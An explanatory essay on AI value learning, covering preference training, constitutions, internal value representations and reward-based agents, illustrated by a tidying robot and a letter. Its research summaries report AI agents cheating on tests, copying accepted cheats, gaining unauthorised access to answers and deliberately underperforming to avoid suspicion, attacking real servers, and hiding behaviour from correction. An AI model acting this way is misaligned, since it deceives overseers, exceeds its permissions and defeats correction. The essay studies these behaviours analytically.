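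| Answer | Starting probability | Score | After training, $\tau = 1$ | After training, $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask the family | 20% | 1.5 | 49% | 0.1% |
| B: recycle it | 79.9% | 0.1 | 48% | under 0.1% |
| C: it's only a photocopy | 0.1% | 4 | 3% | 99.9% |

With the stronger penalty, the false answer stays rare because the starting model almost never gave it. With the weaker penalty, it replaces all the other answers. But the penalty discourages good and bad changes from the starting model alike, so the setting that holds back C also leaves B at 48 per cent. The starting model's habits therefore limit both the damage from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one.

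Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked how this kind of training changes a model's priorities. In their test, which comes from a psychological study of politeness, a speaker privately rates a cake from one to five stars and must choose what to tell the baker. People who want to be both kind and informative call a one-star cake "not amazing". The researchers inferred from many such choices how much weight a speaker gives to informing the listener, pleasing the listener, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

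In one study, researchers trained two small models on two sets of feedback, using two methods. One used a reward model. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The largest shifts in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback or method did. This is consistent with preference training mostly adjusting the balance among tendencies the model already has. However, both starting models had already been through some instruction training, so the difference between them did not come only from learning to predict text.

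### Written principles

Training on comparisons between responses leaves the standard for good behaviour implicit in thousands of separate judgements. Several developers now also write the standard down in a document called a constitution or model specification, and train the model to follow it. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new AI archetype, which post-training can then bring out in the model.

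Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, carried out a small version of this training on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The original model did not prefer those cheeses or favour America, so it was easy to see whether training had worked.

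Khursheed and colleagues first trained the model to predict synthetic documents about the rules. Next, they had the original model answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, kept the answers that followed it, and trained on those answers with the constitution removed from the instructions. Finally, another language model judged new answers against the constitution, and its verdicts served as the reward.

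The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They also cheated less on written tasks that revealed a flaw in the grading, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful". But on one set of coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, they cheated about as often as before. In a separate test of harmful behaviour by agents, two of the three trained models did somewhat worse than the original.

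Here the model is rewarded for satisfying a judge's interpretation of a text. The text may leave out what a particular owner cares about, and the judge sees only what the model wrote. The model also has to apply a rule such as "respect people's belongings" to a sheet of paper that looks like rubbish. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

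### Tasks that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the judge with a check of the final answer or a set of tests. This removes the rater's preference for confident prose and allows training on tasks that would take people too long to grade. But the tests are still a proxy for what the user wants. If three out of 100 tests are faulty, a correct program scores 97, while one that detects the faulty tests and returns the wrong answers needed to pass them scores 100. Earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading is called reward hacking.

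Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a model on written principles protects it from learning to cheat. They further trained the original gpt-oss-20b and versions already trained on a constitution in coding environments where cheating was possible. On one set of impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The constitution-trained versions also learned to cheat, although the constitution has a rule against gaming evaluations. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce the cheating, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats than of the original model's.

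Some of the earlier training survived. On the written tasks, which looked nothing like the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original. In a parallel experiment, the researchers rewarded breaking a different rule. When the constitution-trained models broke it, 92 per cent of the time their written reasoning included an argument that the rule did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. These models had retained the rule but no longer followed it. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference, though the reasons in this experiment were rather contrived, since they justified honesty and avoiding harm by appeal to American interests.

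One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, without learning to bully as they would if praised for real bullying. The model still learns the shortcut, but is less likely to behave badly elsewhere as a result.

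Training on tasks whose results can be checked contributes little directly to value learning, because no test can determine whether a letter is precious to its owner. It does strengthen the planning that a value learner needs, but it may also reward something other than what the user wanted.

### Evaluations inside the network

If post-training builds a real link between values and behaviour, the network should contain something that ranks outcomes or actions. Researchers have found several candidates, which measure quite different things.

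In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's internal estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. This is close to a value function in reinforcement learning and need not have any connection with human values. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, its next paragraph satisfies the rule at some point in the text. The value axis is the average difference between Qwen3-8B's activations on the text after that point and on the text before it.

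The axis also tracked confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations along it fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. When the researchers pushed the activations towards high value, the model corrected itself less often. When they pushed them the other way, it expressed more doubt.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. Before training, the axis was most active on the favoured word in 21 per cent of trials, which is close to chance. After training, this rose to 36.2 per cent. Preference training had therefore shifted an internal estimate, even though nothing in the training referred to it. Models told to use their favoured word in the names of functions and variables also wrote code with fewer explanatory comments,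 as if the word had made them more confident in the program.

But in nearly two thirds of trials, the axis still peaked on some other word. Raising an option's value while the model read the list also did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable the word is. A robot with such an axis could be very confident in its tidying while throwing the letter away.

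Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences between states of the world, which are closer to what an evaluator needs. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that a model picks outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ is then

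$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula serves the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry formula but lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the preferences have some influence outside forced choices between two options, although the questions did not test whether the models would act on their answers.

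Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, which is a bad sign for revising those preferences. These models are old, and the implied exchange rates come from curves fitted to many brief answers, so they do not show what any model would do with real lives at stake. Mazeika and colleagues also used training to move a model's utilities towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

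A model's preferences can be consistent and still differ from what people want. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios and found that 99.78 per cent of sampled triples were free of cycles. The model mostly agreed with education experts when they agreed with one another, but it also took firm positions on questions that divided them. For instance, it favoured emotional responsiveness, although only one of the 17 experts in the final round wanted AI to provide emotional support directly without also referring learners to people.

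In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave each model 150,000 queries and placed models and people in a common space defined by Schwartz's ten values. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. Some of the distance between models and people may arise because the models responded to designed scenarios while the people answered a survey. Still, models that cluster so tightly can't match most of their users by default, and would have to learn what each user values and act on it.

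Acting on values stated in a prompt depends partly on a second mechanism. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model expresses without instructions with those it expresses when a prompt tells it to prioritise one, such as tradition. For each value, they extracted one direction from the model's activations in each condition. The two directions overlapped, and either could change what the model expressed, but each also had a distinct part. The part specific to unprompted values made answers more varied, while the part specific to prompted values strengthened obedience to instructions in general, even in translation. A model that acts on an owner's stated values may therefore be relying partly on a general tendency to comply, which would lead it to follow a bad instruction just as readily.

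### Cheating and good conduct in the same models

Experiments on behaviour test the link more directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to get past it, so an honest agent could either fail the test or report it. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work.

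When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of those that saw it cheated as well. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was labelled rejected instead, but most still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. A single sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

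Every agent's instructions always included the rule against cheating, and the weights never changed, so the agents had the relevant knowledge. Part of the effect may be practical, since the record showed agents how to write code that passes. But the effect of the labels suggests that the agents also treated acceptance as permission. Warnings from honest teammates counteracted this. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

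Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the other models. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model act on human values under social pressure. The effect may not hold in every setting. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

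Developers' own tests show the same mixture. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several of them:

- Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt and the reasoning did not mention grading.
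- Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were not, and this distinction grew during training.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- METR found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with one of its standard set-ups in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

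According to a public summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, "task cheating" increased more in post-training than any other kind of misaligned behaviour (*Reward Hacking*). Anthropic still considered the model its best-aligned so far by a clear margin, according to the same summary (*Section 4a*). It also thought the model posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had made, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic later rated the conduct of Claude Mythos 5 slightly below that of Mythos Preview but above that of most earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties.

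These assessments are probably right about ordinary use, where outright misconduct seems to be rare, but they are less reassuring about long tasks with a definite score. Khursheed and colleagues mention two recent incidents. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

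### A decent character or a good grade

Researchers have offered two accounts of post-training to explain this combination. Marks and colleagues hold that predictive training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to many earlier writers, including Steven Byrnes, who has his own account of what imitation and reward each contribute. In Marks and colleagues' account, each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is. That would explain why models trained to write insecure code, with no other change, have gone on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in general.

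Evidence from inside networks offers some support for this account. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals. If the account is correct, value learning gets a large head start, because a considerate human character is already inclined to ask before throwing away a dead man's letter.

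In the other account, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that training strengthens the patterns inside a model that lead to rewarded behaviour. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the faulty tests and gets a high score from the reward model. If the reward is flawed, training therefore favours other motives over the ones the developers intended. An agent that pursues reward itself would earn more, and so would an agent with some distant goal that behaves well in order to be deployed. A combination of narrower motives, each suited to one type of reward, could do as well as either.

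Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect selection to fully determine a model's behaviour, because training never optimises it completely and the pretrained model's habits still matter. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour, and think it could explain less after much larger amounts of reinforcement learning. The two accounts are therefore partly compatible, and the practical question is which better predicts what a given model will do.

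Ordinary good behaviour doesn't show whether a model has a decent character or seeks a good grade, because both lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards decency. A test that distinguishes them has to change what the model believes the grader rewards, and nothing else. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then faces a coding task that it can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model with an honest character should keep the promise in both cases, whereas a grade-seeker should keep it only when it believes the grader rewards honesty.

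They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In related tests on coding style, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

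This strongly favours the second account for these versions of o3, but they had received no safety training, so the result does not show what a released model would do. Running the same test on a finished model and on the version from before its character training would be much more informative. If character training only taught the model that graders like honesty, the gap should reappear as soon as new documents contradict this. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be a weaker test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did this and sided with the user.

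Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss what they call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward should accept, even if it can predict that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A model with a decent character should refuse, but so should one that is hiding some other goal until after deployment, which makes a refusal harder to interpret than an acceptance.

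A single model may also fit both accounts in different situations. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that cheats in coding tasks and behaves well in conversation, and the constitution-trained models in Khursheed and colleagues' study kept some of their good behaviour outside the environments that rewarded cheating. The current evidence seems to fit such a mixture best, with a model acting something like a character in conversation and attending more to the grader in tasks that resemble scored training. When tidying a flat, the robot could have a reason to ask about the letter if it treats the job as a favour for someone, but if it treats the job as a checklist, the letter is safe only if someone listed it.

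## Systems that learn from reward without human examples

Most of a language model's considerate habits originate in text that people wrote, but some researchers want to build capable systems without that text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They argue that training on human judgement limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters would underestimate.

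Games provide the best evidence for this view. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Huang and Lin report in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for AlphaGo. On the usual rating scale, a player 1,300 points behind should win fewer than one game in 1,000. In mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more with a proof-checking program.

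Unlike a flat, Go and formal proof come with a perfect test of success. Silver and Sutton's agent would learn a world model from one long stream of experience lasting years. In their example, a health assistant considers recommending a gym or a podcast. Its world model predicts how each recommendation would change the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversation, and a planner compares the predictions. The agent corrects the model when its predictions turn out wrong.

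People would still be part of that experience. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans. A household robot that learned this way would benefit from modeling its owner closely, since the owner causes much of what happens to it. It would probably do better at the first two parts of value learning than a MuZero trained on Pong. But it would have to learn from experience that people keep some old paper, a fact that appears thousands of times in a language model's training text.

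### Who is building it, and where the goals would come from

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. By April it had raised \$1.1 billion at a \$5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia invested in the company, describe a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training or imitation and discovers everything from motor skills to science through its own actions.

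Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent always needs to update its approximations. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. In Sutton's OaK (Options and Knowledge) design, the agent learns what happens when it follows an "option", a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door". Planning with options would let a robot reason about Tuesday's rubbish collection without imagining every movement in between.

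Silver and Sutton's paper contains the fullest account of where such an agent's goals would come from. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after an action instead of what a rater thought of it beforehand. A rater might judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would depend on whether the user enjoyed the cake. The world offers plenty of other signals, such as exam results, costs and hours of sleep. A neural network would select and combine them to suit the user's goal. In the simplest version, the reward at time $t$ would be a weighted sum of signals $x_i$:

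$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

For "improve my fitness", the signals might be resting heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to maximise $r$, while a slower process adjusts the weights $w$ according to how satisfied the user says they are. Silver and Sutton think a little human feedback could guide a great deal of autonomous learning and correct a bad reward in time, for instance when a system told to make paperclips starts to alarm people.

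In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) quotes Silver's suggestion on DeepMind's podcast that the overall goal could be to support human well-being, with the system reading people's signals of distress and happiness. Silver added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton's research programme generally takes the reward as given and treats it as one special number among the agent's inputs. Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether the fear that AIs won't cooperate reflects anything about AIs, or only people's suspicion of the unfamiliar.

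The proposal includes a kind of value learning, since the weights depend on evidence about what the user wants. But the weights apply only to the signals the system has. Suppose a tidying robot's signals are clear floor space, noise and electricity use. Pulping the letter changes none of them, so no choice of weights makes the robot spare it. A network that takes raw video as input could in principle detect the letter, but it would be a learned evaluator and would have the blind spots that planners find in such evaluators.

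### Why competent behaviour needs an explanation

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of AI systems that learn as brains do, thinks that learning from reward without human examples leads by default to an agent with no concern for people. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from the fact that random actions never build a company or develop a new science. If an AI system does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.

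Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. One is imitation, in which the system does what a skilled person would do. The other is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring about the future it prefers. Consequentialism includes both reinforcement learning and planning.

An AI system that learns by imitating people also picks up human motives. In predictive training, a network that sees the letter "a" come next learns to output "a" in the same place, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, points out that nothing like this happens in people. Hearing a sentence and saying it involve different signals in the brain, with no simple translation between them. People do copy one another, but only when they want to. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding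 if someone you admire takes it up than if someone you despise does. A language model copies people without any such wish, and most of what it copies isn't ruthless because most people aren't.

An agent that learns from reward has no such inheritance. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing gets it, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Learning what Ahmed wants also doesn't make the observer want him to get it, just as a hunter can work out what prey wants without wanting the prey to get it.

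If the robot in the flat were such an agent, rewarded for clear floors, a good world model would include the owner's attachment to the letter, because the attachment helps predict what the owner will do. The robot could infer it from a single glance at the worn fold. It could even rank outcomes just as the owner would, since it needs that ranking to predict when the owner will get angry and switch it off, and its planner could be excellent. But it would use all of this to keep the floors clear, and the owner's ranking would affect its choices only where the owner might get in the way. It would have the first four parts of a value learner but lack the link from the owner's values to its own behaviour.

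Such a robot might treat the letter well for years. Byrnes argues that if cooperation benefits an agent without social motives in 95 per cent of situations, it will cooperate only in those. He thinks more practice at cooperating doesn't change this, just as lessons in empathy have reportedly taught some psychopaths to fake empathy better.

### Can programmers just reward the right thing?

Byrnes argues that putting the owner's values into the reward is hard, because a reward function is computer code and an agent maximises what the code measures. If a capable fitness agent is rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes signs of happiness, the agent could produce them with drugs. Small versions of this are common. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* describes an experiment in which an evolutionary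 algorithm produced a program to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The program won by default because it played moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

Adjusting the weights on the reward signals doesn't help if every available reward has this defect. Byrnes calls the space of weighted signals a "100-dimensional snake pit". Using a trained network as the reward moves the problem into the network. Byrnes suggests imagining a clever person paid for years to maximise the score a language model gives their actions. They would probably become very good at tricking the model.

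The agent may also come to want something other than the reward, because planners usually rely on a learned value function, whose estimates for unfamiliar outcomes can be wrong. Similarly, many people refuse an addictive drug that their brains would reward, because they have already learned to see addiction as bad. Some even take medicines that stop the drug from being rewarding. Most people would applaud this, but an agent that edited its own reward function in the same way would alarm its programmers.

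Developers have always handled such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. This works as long as the system can't anticipate the intervention. A good enough planner would treat the intervention as another obstacle and hide whatever might provoke it. Byrnes therefore expects the method to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while before it fails, which would make the failure hard to predict.

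One reader objected that reinforcement learning might produce a loose collection of habits instead of an agent that thinks about reward. Byrnes accepts that it might, but says the argument holds either way. An agent can be inconsistent, make mistakes and want many things, and still be ruthless if it doesn't care about people.

This seems right as a claim about what training doesn't guarantee, but the argument from there to near-certain ruthlessness is weaker. It assumes that rewards will stay crude, and that an agent raised among people who constantly adjust its reward won't develop a stable habit of caring about them. Byrnes's reason is that "the supervisor smiles" is easier to learn than "be nice" and comes closer in time to the reward. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in an agent capable of learning both.

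### Why people are not ruthless

Human brains are a difficult case for the argument, because Byrnes thinks they too choose actions by reward and planning, yet most people are reasonably kind. He answers that evolution gave people innate social drives. The brain's reward function has terms for pain and for eating when hungry, but also something like a drive to feel liked or admired. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) calls an important part of this "Approval Reward" and gives it a large role in morality and self-image.

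Most reward functions in AI respond to what the agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes believes that the social part of the human reward function also responds to what the person is thinking. A reward that depends only on actions and their results can punish only the lies that somebody detects, so it teaches an agent to avoid getting caught. If the reward could also respond to the thought of deceiving a friend, even a lie that nobody would ever discover could feel bad.

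In the discussion of Byrnes's essay on Silver and Sutton, a reader asked about a captured revolutionary who dies under torture to protect a secret, and so seems to refuse reward. Byrnes replied that pain counts against keeping the secret and the drive to feel admired counts for it, so both are real rewards and the stronger one wins. The reader then asked why people don't form groups and admire one another all day. Byrnes had some ideas but no confident answer, because he doesn't yet fully understand the drives.

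Nobody understands the innate human drives well enough to write them as a reward function. "Pain is bad" is only a convenient description of what certain circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem do, and the description of the social drives is much vaguer. Byrnes thinks that a workable design probably exists, and that programmers might even improve on the human version by weakening the drive for status, but they would first need to know how to write that drive into the reward function.

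Even a perfect copy of these drives would not quite produce a value learner. A robot that wants to be liked could try to please its owner by replacing a ruined letter with a good forgery, as people with normal social drives might. A robot that acts on its owner's values has to care about what happens to the letter even when no admiration depends on it. Approval Reward may produce some of that care through self-image, since people also like to think well of themselves, but how reliably it would do so in a machine is unknown.

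### Adding reward to a system that imitates people

Developers of language models could avoid the problem by first training a model to imitate humans and adding reward later. If the model begins with roughly human motives, it might keep them as it gets better at pursuing goals.

Byrnes agrees that this describes language models up to about 2024. In *Foom & Doom 2* he estimates that 99 per cent of their competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures for a network's chance of writing a difficult proof. An untrained network's chance is $10^{-50}$. Predictive training raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human preferences to 1 per cent, and training on checkable tasks to 30 per cent. Predictive training therefore contributes about 156 of the 164 doublings needed, or 95 per cent, which is less than his estimate of 99 but still nearly all of the improvement.

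The importance of the last step depends on the measure, however. A user would notice that step most, because it turns a system that nearly always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. If no human had found the proof, predictive training might leave the chance of success at $10^{-12}$. If reward then raised that chance to 10 per cent, reward would supply over a fifth of the doublings.

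There is good reason to expect learning from reward to be slow. A network trained to predict text learns from every token, while an attempt at a proof may yield only a pass or fail. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, each result carries on average about 0.08 bits of information. One reader of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes's 2026 restatement of this view, concluded that reward mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has. Others have pointed to experiments in which reward seems to have produced abilities the original model lacked.

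Byrnes expects reward to change motives as well as abilities. Training on human preferences selects for nice behaviour, but it doesn't change the proportion that is nice only until an opportunity arises, because that behaviour looks the same as the rest. Training on checkable tasks selects for success by any available means, which favours the opportunistic behaviour. He describes this as an exchange rate, in which a system gains competence but loses some good character, and says he doesn't know whether better training could eliminate the loss.

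Results from 2026 suggest that models vary a lot in how much they cheat for reward. The late version of o3 that broke its promise whenever the grader seemed to reward doing so fits Byrnes's account well. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, fits it less well, because it reported the faulty test every time and never cheated. Byrnes was also too optimistic in one respect. In 2025 he called o3's dishonesty a minor fault that companies would correct very soon without new ideas, but METR was still finding high rates of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol.

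### How far imitation can go

Byrnes also replies that imitation can't reach superintelligence. He proposes a test that he thinks today's language models would fail, in which someone seals millions of them in a box with a simulated world, waits the equivalent of thousands of years, and opens it. Humanity passed a similar test by inventing language, science and industry with brains that have hardly changed since the Stone Age.

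To succeed, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up over the centuries. Byrnes argues that they must therefore select ideas by what works, which is consequentialism again, and that the influence of the original human text would fade as the selected ideas replaced it. If each round of learning preserved 95 per cent of that influence, about 8 per cent would remain after 50 rounds.

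One commenter's good answer to this is that people in the box would also select ideas by what works, but wouldn't become ruthless, because they would still have their social instincts when selecting. If a language model has learned something like those instincts by imitation, it might use them the same way. The commenter also wondered whether competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. If so, a model with fixed weights and good notes might be able to invent things too.

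Byrnes replied that language models can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which Joe changes during the month. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and all the usual misunderstandings of it, but not how to make sense of a subject that appears nowhere in its training data.

Mathematical results from 2026 count against a strong version of this claim. By July, someone using Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), considered very unlikely to come from brute force. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, thinks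 the proof uses a completely new construction. The imaginary optimist in Byrnes's essay of February 2026 claims that language models, like human experts, can take one small step beyond existing knowledge, but both of these results went further than that.

These systems don't settle the sealed-box test, because they had centuries of human mathematics to draw on and because mathematics has an exact check on whether an idea works, which is the selection mechanism that Byrnes says open-ended progress needs. Byrnes allowed for two outcomes: either language models stay limited, or someone modifies them to search effectively for whatever succeeds, and they become ruthless. In February he thought the first more likely, but the second now looks more relevant than it did then. His prediction that such systems will be ruthless by default has so far come true only in part.

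### Serving whatever goals people have

Jacob Cannell proposes an objective that avoids specifying human values. An agent would optimise other agents' empowerment, meaning their ability to reach whatever goals they have. Researchers commonly measure empowerment by how much a person's actions $A$ can determine a later state $S'$:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If every action has a definite result, $E$ is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about.

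Suppose the owner could keep the letter, frame it, give it to a sister or throw it away. These four possible results give the owner $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If the robot has pulped the letter, only one result remains and the empowerment is 0. The robot therefore has a reason to spare the letter even if it doesn't know what the letter means to anyone. It also has a reason to leave its off switch working, since switching the robot off is one of the owner's options.

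But the owner can also keep, frame, give away or throw out a pizza menu, so it is worth 2 bits too. The measure counts options however much or little anyone cares about them. So Cannell's proposal gives the robot a sensible default while it is ignorant, but little help in deciding what to throw away.

Byrnes tests a proposed reward by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it and considering what would follow. Empowerment does better than most proposals, but he thinks all the obvious ones would fail, and this one might too. If the owner decides to burn the letter, doing so reduces their future options, so the robot has a reason to hide the matches. Marriage and retirement also reduce options. Byrnes has also argued that agents can cooperate without friendship or compassion, but that nearly everyone would think a future without them a bad one. Such a future could still get a very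 high empowerment score. A smaller pointing problem also remains, because the designer must tell the robot which part of its world model is the owner and what counts as the owner's action.

### Learning after deployment

Sutton says that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning was continual. Language models are the exception, since developers normally fix their weights before release. Anything the model learns later has to fit in the text it is reading, which can include notes it wrote in earlier conversations.

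Good notes may be enough for one owner's belongings, but Byrnes doubts they would be enough for whole new fields of knowledge, because models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material that their weights don't already cover. Updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites something old. A robot that spends a month learning a new kitchen might forget about the letter. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that the network can go on learning.

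An agent built to learn from experience would revise its world model and policy throughout its life, and in Silver and Sutton's design it would also revise its reward. This continual revision is the sixth part of value learning, and no other design in this comparison provides for it so directly. Silver and Sutton expect such an agent to notice when it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. For example, if the owner looks upset about a missing menu, the robot can start keeping menus.

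The same process can make the robot lose values that it had right. People correct only the mistakes they notice, and often late. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 3 for tidiness on the day it clears away the father's letter, and a penalty of 100 when the owner discovers the loss a year later. If the robot discounts future rewards and penalties by 1 per cent a day, the penalty is equivalent to only $100 \times 0.99^{365} \approx 2.6$ on the day it clears the letter away, so getting rid of the letter gives a small net reward. A robot that had started out careful with old paper would learn to be less careful, and each day without a complaint would reinforce the change.

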